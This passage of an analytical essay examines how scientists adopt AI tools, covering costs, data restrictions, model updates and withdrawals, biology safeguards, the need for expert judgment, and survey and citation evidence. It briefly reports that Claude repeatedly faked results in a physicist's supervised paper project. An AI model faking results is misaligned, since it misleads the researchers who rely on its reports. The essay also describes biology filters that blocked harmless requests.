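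Training a model is a separate expense, which most scientists never face because the developer has already paid it. A laboratory that wants its own specialised model must pay for training, and the cost is closer to that of an instrument than a subscription. Running 64 rented processors continuously for three weeks would cost about $81,000 at the assumed rent, excluding data preparation and repeats of failed runs.

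Subsidies also hide some of the cost. Anthropic's free subscriptions last a year and OpenAI's programme runs through 2027. Token prices may well have fallen by the time they end, but a laboratory that has reorganised its work around an agent will probably be using it more, so its bill could still rise.

### Data that cannot leave

A cloud tool can only work on data that users send it. Claude Science limits this data by keeping raw datasets on the laboratory's machines and sending Claude only what each step of the analysis needs. But Anthropic still processes the contents of the prompts and answers. If a hospital forbids staff to send any part of a patient's record to an outside company, including even one row of a patient table in a prompt would break its rules.

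The most capable models can come with stricter conditions. Anthropic reserves its Mythos models for organisations it has vetted and, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. It is developing a system that would store this data on the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is available, a laboratory that has promised its research partners that no outsider will hold their data may have to negotiate an exception or do without the models.

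A laboratory can avoid the problem by running an open model on its own processors, but it faces many of the delays of buying an instrument. Institutions that hold many confidential records can share one such system among their researchers, much as they share a sequencer. Researchers who work with public data do not have this problem, so cloud delivery should speed up adoption less in clinical research than in astronomy, for example.

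### Models that change

Central updates can both help and harm the same user. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost users who pay by the token 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. A microscope maker could not give all its customers a better and cheaper machine twice in five months.

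A model that is better on average can still be worse at a particular task, however. In the protein experiment, when each model worked on all the targets at once, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs bound their targets, compared with 22.6% for the less capable Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 produced working designs against TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, and Mythos Preview produced none. Anthropic could not explain why. A laboratory working on TNFα would have had worse results after switching to the stronger model.

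The laboratory can't assume that its checks on one version hold for the next. If validation takes two months and the vendor replaces the model every three, the laboratory spends most of its time validating. It can stay on the old version while the vendor offers it, but once the vendor retires that version, nobody can repeat the work exactly. Claude Science saves the code and computing environment behind each result, so a colleague can rerun the calculation later, but they might not be able to get a retired model to make the same choices about what to calculate. By contrast, a microscope's owner can keep using it after the manufacturer goes out of business, at least until it needs a replacement part.

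### Central withdrawal

Cloud delivery lets a company release a model to everyone on the same day, and also withdraw it. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Claude Science came out on June 30. Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* reported that the company was still preparing to bring Fable 5 back worldwide at the time. Anthropic restored both models on July 1.

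In Jones's formula, a withdrawn tool has an m of zero, so c is zero however low the price. Export controls on a microscope would stop new shipments, but laboratories that already had one could keep working. When a vendor withdraws a cloud model, existing and new users all lose access at the same time, so a scientist can't borrow a neighbour's access as they could if their microscope broke.

The interruption lasted 19 days, which is very short compared with adoption lags measured in years, and scientists could turn to older models or other companies. The protein-design programs that Claude operated in Anthropic's experiment were public, so laboratories with their own copies did not depend on the company. The interruption is more likely to have a lasting effect on planning, because a group about to start a three-year project has a reason to keep a second supplier or a downloaded model in reserve,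 and both take time to set up and check.

### Restrictions on biology

Anthropic has limited what biologists can do with Fable for much longer. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Automated filters passed these questions to a less capable model. The safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average across all subjects, but they affected nearly everything for a biologist. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

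In August, Anthropic announced retrained filters that cut these transfers by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Students and doctors benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and the company acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Later that month, it confirmed that protein design was still unavailable on Fable 5.

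The restriction still held for ordinary users in November. The benchmark results for the new models include a protein-design score for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2. The two are the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes such differences to Fable's safeguards. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos through a verification programme, however. OpenAI has a comparable scheme for institutions that already have a service agreement with it. OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers, and it reviews an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access.

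How much the restriction hinders a biologist depends on how good the next-best model is. In the same benchmark, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on protein design, and Opus 5.5, which is easier to access, scored 82.6%. Opus was tested with its safeguards switched off, so an ordinary user might get worse results. If the gap is that small, the restriction delays few projects by much. It could matter more in work where only the strongest model succeeds.

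Vetting also changes who gets a tool first. A university with a biosafety office and a contracts department can complete such an application far more easily than a new group at a small institution. These are often the same universities that could afford the first microarrays and sequencers, so laboratories may adopt AI models for the most sensitive biology in much the same order as they bought instruments.

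## Natural-language interfaces and the need for expert judgment

A biologist with access to a capable model still needs three skills to get useful results from it. Suppose she has measured gene activity in drug-treated and untreated cells. She has to operate the software, which means formatting files correctly, installing packages and typing commands that run. She also has to choose the right analysis. If a colleague processed all the treated cells on Monday and all the untreated cells on Tuesday, a difference between the two days could look like an effect of the drug. Finally, she has to know which question matters, because a sound analysis can still compare two things that nobody in her field has reason to compare.

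Plain-language instructions clearly make software easier to operate. It is less clear how much they help users choose an analysis, and people disagree about whether AI can choose the research question at all.

### Operating the software

Biologists have often needed a separate program for each job, each with its own commands and file formats. Claude Science lets them use many of these programs through one conversation. According to Anthropic, it can run Evo 2, Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, specialised models that work on DNA sequences or molecular structures. A laboratory can also save its own procedure as a "skill" that Claude Science uses automatically in later sessions, so one person who understands the procedure can set it up for everyone else.

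Coding agents have done something similar for programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. It counted a session as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Among sessions that produced code, 34% were verified successes for people in software-related jobs and 29% for people in other jobs. By a looser standard that included partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%.

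People outside software therefore did nearly as well as the professionals. The comparison may overstate their ability, since professionals probably attempt harder tasks and many scientists already know some programming. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code. Even so, a gap of only five percentage points is strong evidence that scientists don't need a programmer's training to get working code.

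### Who adopted AI before chatbots

An easier interface should also change which scientists adopt AI. *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2023) provides a baseline from the years before chatbots, when AI mostly meant machine-learning methods that a team had to program or adapt for itself. The study uses publications from 1980 to 2020 in OpenAlex, a database that covers all the sciences. It compares scientists who had adopted AI with matched scientists who had not, which helps to remove differences due to field, generation and the state of the technology.

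Scientists were more likely to adopt AI if they had previously worked with computer scientists or experienced AI users, or if their institution published a lot of AI research. Past work with early-career researchers also predicted adoption, which Bianchini and colleagues take as a sign that junior scientists were teaching senior ones. They also link adoption to a personal trait, a "taste for exploration". Access to a powerful computer at the scientist's own institution made a difference only in chemistry and the medical sciences.

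Bianchini et al. think that colleagues often passed on "about-knowledge", fairly simple facts about what a technology can do. For example, an ecologist might hear over lunch that a neural network can identify birds from recordings, and so learn that it is worth trying without learning how to train one.

However, too much help could make scientists less likely to keep using a new technique. About half of the scientists who tried AI kept using it, and those whose first project included many computer scientists were less likely to use it again. Bianchini and colleagues suggest that these scientists had relied on specialised skills they did not learn themselves. Teams that brought in a CRISPR specialist ran the same risk.

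Coding agents should weaken several of these predictors. A scientist who can ask for a working program has less need for a computer scientist or a recently trained student, and should find it easier to do a second project alone. Hosted models should also make local computers less important for most laboratories.

Knowledge of what AI can be used for is harder to replace. A chatbot can tell the ecologist about bird recordings, but only if she thinks to ask. Bianchini and colleagues cite a 2023 *Nature* survey in which 80% of the scientists who had tried AI named a lack of skills as an obstacle to using it more, and 35% named a lack of computing resources. Those who had never tried it mostly said they did not find it useful for their research. An easy interface makes up for a lack of skills, but does little for people who see no reason to start.

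Early figures still show marked differences between scientists in their use of coding agents. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* summarises data from February 2026 on scientists whose research records link to a profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Use was higher at leading American universities. Scientists three to ten years past their first publication used Claude Code less than either newer or more senior ones, perhaps because people seeking tenure avoid risks. Differences between fields were small. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists in which twice as many researchers with typically male names used coding agents as those with typically female names.

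Nearly all the researchers with GitHub profiles could already write code, so a lack of programming skill can't explain much of the difference between tenured and assistant professors in that group. Incentives, spare time and contact with other users are more likely explanations, and a simpler interface doesn't directly change any of them.

### Choosing the analysis

The Claude Code study also separated planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. In the average session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and only 20% of the execution decisions.

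Choosing an analysis involves both kinds. A geneticist may decide to compare two groups of patients but leave the agent to handle missing values or set the cut-off for a significant result. These details can change the answer, as the incompatible cut-offs in the opioid studies showed, so the agent may be making scientific choices without the user realizing it.

Users who understood the task got better results. Claude rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale, and the analysis compared sessions that were similar in kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and type of occupation. Novices reached verified success 15% of the time, and users rated intermediate or higher 28% to 33% of the time. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without writing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The expertise ratings and the judgments of success came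 from the same transcripts, so users whose sessions went smoothly may have looked more expert than they were.

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, which is good news for scientists working in their own field. But the ratings were specific to the task. A distinguished cell biologist who borrows a method from physics is still a novice at that task. An easy interface makes it much more tempting to borrow methods this way.

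*Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory* (2026) describes how a team of physicists used Claude for a long calculation in the theory of the strong nuclear force. They divided the work into steps, did some of the algebra with pen and paper, and required Claude to reproduce it before going on. All the problems they found came from wrong assumptions Claude made in intermediate steps when their instructions were not strict enough. After these checks, the result matched a collaborator's calculation, done without Claude, the first time they were compared. Claude could evidently carry out the method, but the team had to know which assumptions to rule out.

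Another approach is a multiverse analysis, which repeats a study's analysis under many reasonable sets of choices instead of picking one. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a researcher gave Claude Code the data from one of their own papers, on how well people label images when shown a model's uncertainty in different ways. They asked it to reproduce the results and then extend them with a multiverse analysis. This used to take a lot of programming. The researcher argues that deciding what to conclude now matters more. If 140 of 200 versions show an effect, somebody still has to decide whether the other 60 were sensible to run.

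### The share of scientists who are AI experts

If using AI well still takes skill, the benefit of better AI depends on how many scientists have that skill. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model this in *AI in Science* by dividing scientists into "ordinary" ones and AI experts. In their model, improvements in AI raise scientific productivity nonlinearly, and the effect is larger when more scientists are experts.

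A simple invented example shows why. Suppose AI can take over a fraction f of the working time that an expert needs for each result, while ordinary scientists get nothing from it. An expert then produces 1/(1 − f) times as much as before. If a share s of scientists are experts, average output per scientist, compared with a world without AI, is:

1 + s × f/(1 − f)

| Share of scientists who are AI experts | AI takes over 25% of the time | 50% | 75% |
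|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 1.17 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.30 | 1.90 | 3.70 |

When the share of working time that AI takes over rises from 50% to 75%, average output rises by 0.2 if 10% of scientists are experts and by 1.8 if 90% are. A field with few experts may also gain more from training than from a better model. With 10% experts and AI that takes over 50% of working time, average output is 1.1. Raising the share of experts to 50% lifts output to 1.5, while the better model lifts it only to 1.3. An interface that turns ordinary scientists into experts has the same effect as training and could work much faster.

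Agrawal and colleagues assume that at least some stages of research still require human judgment. They define judgment as the ability to evaluate the practical and normative significance of actual and possible states of the world, which includes being sensitive to context, weighing conflicting goals, and guessing at causes. They expect judgment to remain hard for AI for about ten years, but they don't rule out that AI will eventually acquire it.

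The example depends heavily on this assumption. If judgment takes up 20% of an expert's time and AI can't do it, f can't exceed 80%, so an expert can produce at most five times as much as before. If AI can do it, that limit disappears. The share of experts would probably matter less too, because a scientist would need little skill to use a tool that could judge its own work.

### How much scientists delegate

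Scientists already let AI work independently for much of a project. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) found a high degree of AI autonomy in 73.3% of Claude Science sessions in biology and biomedicine, compared with 23.7% in ordinary Claude.

Much of a gap that large probably comes from differences between the products and how people use them. People open Claude Science to delegate a long analysis, and ordinary Claude for tasks like editing a paragraph. A biologist can also plan an analysis carefully and then let the software run for two hours, which counts as autonomy even though she made the judgments. But planning and execution overlap. In the Claude Code study, the agent took about 16 actions per instruction when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user kept control of execution. The autonomy in Claude Science may therefore include some decisions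 that scientists used to make.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academics in OpenAI's free programme. The academics asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

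One would expect this if AI still needs expert judgment on difficult work, but it could also mean that difficult requests are harder to phrase, so users need a second attempt to explain what they want. The lack of a reply after the other two-thirds of requests doesn't show that the answers were right, because scientists may have checked them outside the chat or not at all.

Scientists sometimes use AI to help choose their research questions. Liao and colleagues found that scientists who were exploring research directions often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. They still decided which proposal to pursue, but ChatGPT had helped write the list they chose from. When they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

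Scientists seem to use Claude less for ideas than for other work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that sessions clustered around data analysis, although the scientists surveyed rated ideation and data gathering as more important to their results. Perhaps Claude's ideas are not good enough. Scientists may also prefer to come up with ideas themselves because they find it the most interesting part of the job, or they may need only one conversation to find an idea that takes a year to analyse.

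More ideas do not necessarily mean better ones. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a shift towards safer questions. A laboratory with more hypotheses than it can test has a greater need for someone who can judge which ones are worth testing.

### BootLoops

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, has used AI on a problem in his own field and on problems in fields he knew less well. In December 2025, he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical physics paper much as he would a second-year graduate student. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that all the frontier models he tried failed at first and that Claude repeatedly faked results. With his guidance, Claude went through more than 110 drafts, and the paper took two weeks instead of the usual year. Schwartz concluded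 that judging the work's accuracy required domain expertise.

Schwartz then stopped pressing Claude to do the research he had in mind and let it look for problems that suited it. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the resulting toolkit, BootLoops. It contains programs for exact calculation, many of them based on methods for Feynman integrals, which physicists use to predict how particles scatter. The same mathematics can compute Bayesian evidence, a measure of how well a statistical model accounts for data, which biologists use to compare possible evolutionary trees. Few people know both subjects well enough to notice the connection, but language models are trained on text about both.

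The toolkit described in *BootLoops* makes difficult methods much easier to operate. Schwartz (2026) writes that people can use its programs through a language model without fully understanding how they work. Claude also makes many of the decisions about which analysis to use. For a new family of integrals, it works out what kind of geometry is involved, proposes functions the answer could contain, and runs the programs that find the right combination. If a program is missing, Claude writes one and tests it on cases with known answers. The programs do all the arithmetic, so Claude never supplies a number itself. A person sets the targets and the standards.

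Claude found uses for these methods in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of the connections were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable at first, so Schwartz worked with experts in those fields to direct the toolkit towards questions they cared about. For example, if an ecologist already has an estimate accurate to 1%, based on field counts that could be wrong by 20%, an exact answer would be a mathematical achievement but would not change what she believes about the forest.

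BootLoops therefore supports Agrawal and colleagues' assumption, at least for research outside the user's own field. However, it is one physicist's account, and Anthropic published it on its own site. The technical paper reports results only for Feynman integrals and one other integral. It describes other possible applications without results, so it can't show how much the experts improved the work.

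It is also unclear whether the experts supplied tacit knowledge or facts that could be written down. A human physicist new to ecology would probably make the same mistake, for lack of facts about the field. Ecologists could write some of those facts down, such as how accurate field counts are and which disputes depend on them. BootLoops keeps its programs and documentation from one problem to the next, so Claude could reuse such notes without asking an ecologist each time. If the experts relied on tacit knowledge, every new project would need an expert.

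AI's successes on hard problems do not settle whether using it requires expert judgment. The physicist and science writer von Hippel challenged AI companies to solve a problem in his former subfield, and Claude did so within about a month (von Hippel, 2026, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*). He had picked a problem that physicists knew how to solve in principle but that seemed computationally out of reach. In the same month, AI also solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Both achievements required far more than operating a program, but people had chosen the problems. Von Hippel picked the first, and mathematicians had put a prize on the second decades after they first posed it.

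A fairer test of AI's judgment would have specialists rate research questions without knowing whether a colleague or an AI had proposed them, and would then follow the projects for several years. Until someone runs that test, AI seems most likely to come into effective use quickly in fields that already agree on a list of important open problems, because newcomers can start from that list. In a field without one, such as ecology, a newcomer may first need an ecologist's help to choose a question.

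## How widely scientists use AI tools

Nearly half of the scientists in a Google survey published in September 2026 use some form of AI every day. Only about 1.5% of scientific publications from 2024 used a foundation model (a large pretrained AI model that people can adapt to many tasks) as part of the research itself. The gap in dates explains some of the difference, but the figures also measure different things. For example, a scientist who asks a chatbot to tidy her English every morning uses AI daily, but her papers may show no sign of it.

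### What scientists report

Surveys mostly measure whether scientists have tried AI tools and whether they use them routinely. One of the better samples comes from Germany, where in June 2024 Chugunova and colleagues invited every employee of two large research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, to answer questions about AI tools at work. According to a summary of their study, *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, 6,215 researchers completed the survey and were broadly representative of the two organisations. In 2024 and 2025, the academic publisher Wiley asked a narrower question about using AI for research or publication tasks.

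Two more recent surveys come from AI companies. Anthropic recruited 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 for a study that offered them Claude subscriptions, so people curious about AI had more reason to answer. Codreanu and colleagues carried out the other for Google.

| Survey | Date | Trial | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| German research organisations | June 2024 | 78% use AI at work at least sometimes | 26% use it daily or more often |
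| Wiley | 2024 | 45% use AI for research or publication tasks | |
| Wiley | 2025 | 62% use AI for research or publication tasks | |
| Anthropic, social scientists | Early 2026 | 81% have used generative AI in their research | 20% use coding agents more than once a week |
| Google | 2026 | | Nearly half use AI daily |

The German figures come from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025), which reports that 22.2% of the researchers never used AI for work. The German and Wiley figures for 2024 differ by 33 percentage points. Wording probably explains much of this gap, because the German survey asked about AI tools in general, so a researcher who used one only to translate emails could have counted as a user.

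Wiley's two figures also give a rough growth rate. If the surveys were a year apart and every researcher will eventually use AI for these tasks, the logistic growth rate b is about 0.7 per year, and adoption takes a little over six years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. If only 80% ever will, b is about 1 and the rise takes about four and a half years, similar to microarrays. Two data points are weak evidence for a curve, but they don't suggest unusually fast adoption.

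Early uptake of AI tools was much faster, though. After microarrays were described in *Science* in 1991, citations to the early articles took about six years to pass 10% of their peak. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by 2024 almost half of Wiley's respondents were using AI in their research or publishing. Part of this difference arises because a survey can count new users at once, while a paper takes months or years to appear. Even so, software seems to have made adoption start several years earlier without making it much faster after that.

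The survey of social scientists shows that, within one group, many more people can try AI tools than use them routinely. Four in five had used generative AI, but only one in five regularly used a coding agent. Part of the gap exists because the two figures cover different tools. Someone who used a chatbot every day but never used an agent would count only in the first. Agents were also new to most of the respondents. Anthropic ran the survey about two months after agents became a popular topic of discussion, and counted only those that work through a programmer's command line.

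There is less evidence that scientists use AI tools effectively. Over the previous six months, the social scientists who used coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers and started about 10% more projects than colleagues in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. Perhaps too little time had passed, or agents help more with first drafts than with final corrections. Early adopters may also have been more productive to begin with, and Anthropic is running a randomised experiment to test this. In several surveys, scientists say that AI saves them hours of work, but their own estimates of time saved are weak evidence that their results have changed.

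### AI models in published papers

In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing, examined papers to find out how often AI does part of the research. They listed 1,629 foundation models released by 2024 and found 522,248 papers that cited at least one of them. They then used a language model to classify about 1.4 million individual citations, with three sentences of context for each.

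The classifier distinguished between researchers merely mentioning a model, using it unchanged, and customising it by training it further. For example, if a biologist mentions an image-recognition model only in her introduction, the paper doesn't count as adoption. If she runs the model on her microscope images, it counts as use, and if she first retrains the model on cells she labelled by hand, it counts as customisation. Trišović and colleagues checked the classifier's output and adjusted their totals for its errors. Without that adjustment, a leading language model's classifications would have overstated adoption by 22% and customisation by 124%.

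By this measure, adoption rose about 25-fold, from 0.06% of publications in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024, or roughly 50% a year. In 2023, an estimated 60,500 papers used a foundation model and 20,700 customised one. Citations to the early microarray articles grew 22-fold from 1995 to 1998. The comparison is rough because one figure covers all of science and the other a small set of articles, but it provides no evidence that software always spreads faster.

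One reason may be that most of these models were not easy to use. Vision models, which analyse images, made up 62% of adoption, and language models only 25%. A typical adopter downloaded a model and wrote code to run it, so the models were cheap to obtain but took considerable skill to use. Of the models adopted since 2019, 78% had weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that anyone could download.

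Use of closed models, which scientists generally reach through a company's service, grew by 423% a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 24% a year for open models. At those rates, use of closed models would multiply by about 143 in three years, and use of open models by about 1.9. Easier delivery can't explain all of the difference, because closed models started from a very low base and many of them were large language models that could do new things. But one would expect this pattern if running a model oneself had been a serious obstacle.

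Over the most recent five years, treating every citing paper as an adopter would have counted 260 adopters for every 100 real ones. Papers that cite microarray work without using the technique probably inflate the microarray counts too, but this doesn't affect the growth rate if their share stays constant.

The MIT count also misses some use. It misses a paper if the researchers never cite the model, or if they cite it once in passing and use it later without another citation. The team could read only open-access papers, and its database is mostly English-language work, so it weighted the results to correct for some of the gaps.

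*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) uses a broader definition of AI and covers far more literature, analysing more than 227 million scholarly works published between 1960 and 2024. A language model copied out the sentences in each abstract that described the method, and a second step listed the methods and marked which were AI. This separates a paper that classifies tumours with a neural network from one that discusses what AI means for hospitals. To check the results, three people independently annotated each of 911 abstracts.

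Castro-Torres and colleagues also found that AI-based research grew exponentially after 2015, but it clustered in a few topics closely tied to computer science and often relied on familiar statistical methods. Wealthy countries published the most AI papers per person, while AI papers made up the largest share of research output in a belt of countries from Indonesia to Algeria. Low setup costs could explain those high shares, but a national research system that concentrates on engineering and computer science would produce the same pattern.

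Both studies end in 2024, and papers published that year often describe work from 2022 or 2023, when chatbots were new and few scientists had used a coding agent. The publication record therefore mostly shows how an earlier generation of AI spread.

### How 62% and 1.5% can both be right

Wiley's 62% is a share of researchers and includes anyone who uses AI for almost any part of research or publishing. The MIT group's 1.5% is a share of papers and includes a paper only if the researchers used a foundation model as a method and the text around a citation makes that clear.

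Many researchers can use AI even if a classifier detects it in few of their papers. Suppose a hypothetical field publishes 1,000 papers, 620 of them by researchers who use AI. In 95% of those 620, the researchers used AI for wording, background reading or debugging, which few people describe in a methods section. That leaves 31 papers in which a model produced or classified some of the data. If half of these cite the model clearly enough for a classifier to detect its use, the classifier will find 15 or 16 papers, about 1.5% of the field's total.

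The real proportions are unknown, and the dates differ by a year. But the example works even if no one exaggerates in a survey or conceals AI use in a paper. Trišović and colleagues similarly argue that scientific papers should include everything a reader needs to interpret and replicate the results, so a model that never appears in a paper was probably not central to the work.

That is reasonable for a model that measures cells, but less so for a coding agent. If an agent writes an analysis program in an afternoon instead of a month, the scientist may publish a year earlier and cite only the statistical method. This is effective use because the result arrives sooner, but the MIT method would miss it. The method would also count a paper that used a foundation model where an ordinary regression would have given the same answer. The 1.5% is therefore only a rough guide to effective use, and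 is likely to become less accurate as more scientists use AI to write ordinary code.

### Microscopes and supercomputers

Trišović and colleagues compare their result with estimates that about 36% of biomedical studies use microscopy and 8% to 11% of computational science papers rely on supercomputers. They conclude that foundation models could still spread much further if they prove as important as these older tools.

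The comparison suggests a possible ceiling for adoption, but it doesn't show which tool spread faster, because biologists have had microscopes since the seventeenth century. Dividing each share by the tool's age doesn't solve this, because adoption along an S-curve is slow at first. Microscopy's 36% over about 350 years averages a tenth of a percentage point a year, which doesn't match its growth in any actual period.

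A fair comparison would measure the use of each tool across the same fields and the same number of years after scientists could first obtain it, for example eight. The microscopy figure covers biomedicine and the supercomputer figure covers computational work, where those tools are obviously useful, while the 1.5% covers every field. In computer science alone, 19% of papers adopted foundation models in 2024, which is already above the range for supercomputers.

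### Older and smaller models

Scientists who adopt a foundation model rarely choose a new one. In every field that the MIT group studied, the typical model was at least three years old when the paper using it came out. Models were newest in linguistics and chemistry, where their average age was 3.3 years, compared with 5.8 years in materials science and 6.0 in physics.

These ages don't measure how long researchers took to adopt new models. They include the time between choosing a model and publishing, so a model that is four years old in print may have been two years old when the project began. Researchers can also keep using a good model for a long time, and they have good reason to keep one whose errors they know. If half of a field's papers use a brand-new model and the other half use one from ten years ago, the average age is five years, even though there was no delay in adoption for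 half the papers.

The models that scientists adopt have also become small relative to new ones. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that it adjusts during training. In 2015, the average model that scientists adopted was 5.4 times larger than the average new model, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average adopted one. Nearly three-quarters of the models adopted that year had fewer than a billion parameters, compared with just over a quarter of new models. Trišović and colleagues estimate that scientists across all fields had adopted models with at least 100 billion parameters fewer than 10,000 times by 2024.

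They think that cost and technical difficulty plausibly explain why scientists kept using small models. Differences in what the models are used for could also explain part of it. About half of new models were language models, which tend to be very large, while most adopted models analysed images. Counting cells in a photograph, for example, doesn't require a model that can also write text.

It is uncertain whether scientists lost anything by using small models. Papers that used larger models appeared in journals with higher impact factors and received more citations. A model ten times as large was associated with 1.2 times as many citations, after adjustment for field and year. But well-funded groups can more easily run large models and also tend to receive more citations for other reasons. Model size, field and year together explained only about 14% of the variation in citations.

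Using a hosted model avoids much of the difficulty of running a large one, so the size gap may have narrowed since 2024. The average size of adopted models had already begun to rise faster, growing about fourfold between 2022 and 2024. Because companies update chatbots centrally, the age of a chatbot's model is a poor measure of how slowly its users adopt new tools.

### Generative AI and earlier methods

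*This Time Is Different* (2026) compares generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, with earlier AI rather than with microscopes. It tracks three waves of AI in the Dimensions database of publications: deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers; natural-language processing, the older set of methods for analysing text; and generative AI.

The analysis counted papers with relevant terms in their titles or abstracts and fitted an exponential curve to each wave.

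| Wave | Annual growth in papers | Time to double | Peak growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 12.5–18.1% | 4.2–5.9 years | About 50% |
| Natural-language processing | 19.4–20.8% | 3.7–3.9 years | About 40% |
| Generative AI | 33.3–69.2% | 1.3–2.4 years | About 90% |

The fitted rates favor generative AI because its curves start between 2010 and 2018, while those for the other waves start between 1995 and 2005. Interest in all kinds of AI took off around 2015, so the generative AI curves cover mostly boom years, while the others include a long quiet period. Peak rates are a fairer comparison, and generative AI is still well ahead on that measure.

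*This Time Is Different* also separates ready-made tools, such as ChatGPT, from algorithms that researchers build with, such as the transformer (the design behind most language models). Papers on tools were spread more evenly across fields, with a Gini coefficient of 0.451, compared with 0.656 for papers on algorithms (0 means every field has an equal share, and 1 means one field has all the papers). Tool papers had an average of 3.05 authors, and algorithm papers had 4.32. Among tool papers, 19.8% had an author from computer science, compared with 37.6% of algorithm papers.

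This is weaker evidence than it looks that plain-language tools reduce the need for a specialist colleague, because a paper with "ChatGPT" in its abstract may be about ChatGPT. Bianchini and colleagues found that such colleagues mattered a great deal before chatbots. But a lawyer who writes an essay on chatbots and copyright, or a doctor who tests whether a chatbot can pass a medical examination, needs no computer scientist and few co-authors. The database doesn't separate their papers from those of a historian who uses ChatGPT to transcribe ten thousand letters. Papers about ChatGPT would also appear quickly and in every field, including the humanities, where the growth was especially striking.

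Tools accounted for 16,674 of the 113,450 generative AI papers, or about 15%. Most of the papers behind the rapid growth dealt with algorithms, and this work still required about as much help from computer scientists as deep learning did. The growth rates therefore mainly describe generative AI papers as a whole, while the evidence about ease of access comes from the smaller group of tool papers, where it is hardest to distinguish using a tool from discussing it.

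### What company records add

AI companies can see how scientists use their products long before those scientists publish their work. Anthropic's study of scientific use covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, including 128,914 from Claude's general interface and 78,135 from Claude Code. All came from personal plans, so the sample leaves out scientists whose university or company buys access for them.

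*Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (Park, 2026) describes the method in detail, in Korean. One classifier decided whether a session was scientific research, and another assigned it to a field and to one of 7,262 research tasks. The research team kept only these labels. On 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers, the second classifier got the field right 83% of the time and the task 69% of the time. Figures for individual tasks are therefore uncertain, but the results for broad categories barely changed when the team counted only sessions labelled with high confidence.

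The study compares each category's share of sessions with an estimate of its share of research time.

| Task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Writing makes up twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of research time. Data gathering, much of which is physical, makes up well under half as large a share of sessions as of research time. But one session may last two minutes and another may replace a week of programming, so a category with few sessions could still save a lot of work. EconoTimes also notes that scientists may develop ideas during sessions that the classifier labelled as something else.

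Use was also higher for tasks that AI does well. Tasks that Anthropic rated in the top fifth for AI capability appeared about twice as often on Claude as their share of research time would predict, and about four times as often on Claude Code. Tasks in the bottom fifth, most of them physical, hardly appeared. A language model produced both the capability ratings and the session labels, which might make the pattern look clearer than it is.

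OpenAI's study, by Liao and colleagues, covered 1,819 scientists from the summer pilot of the company's free academic programme, rather than a sample of sessions. Zhidongxi's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication 27%. Some 68% of the scientists had sent at least three messages about exploring or refining research ideas. The scientists sent half a million messages in a few months, an average of around 300 each, so many of them had gone well beyond trying the tools out.

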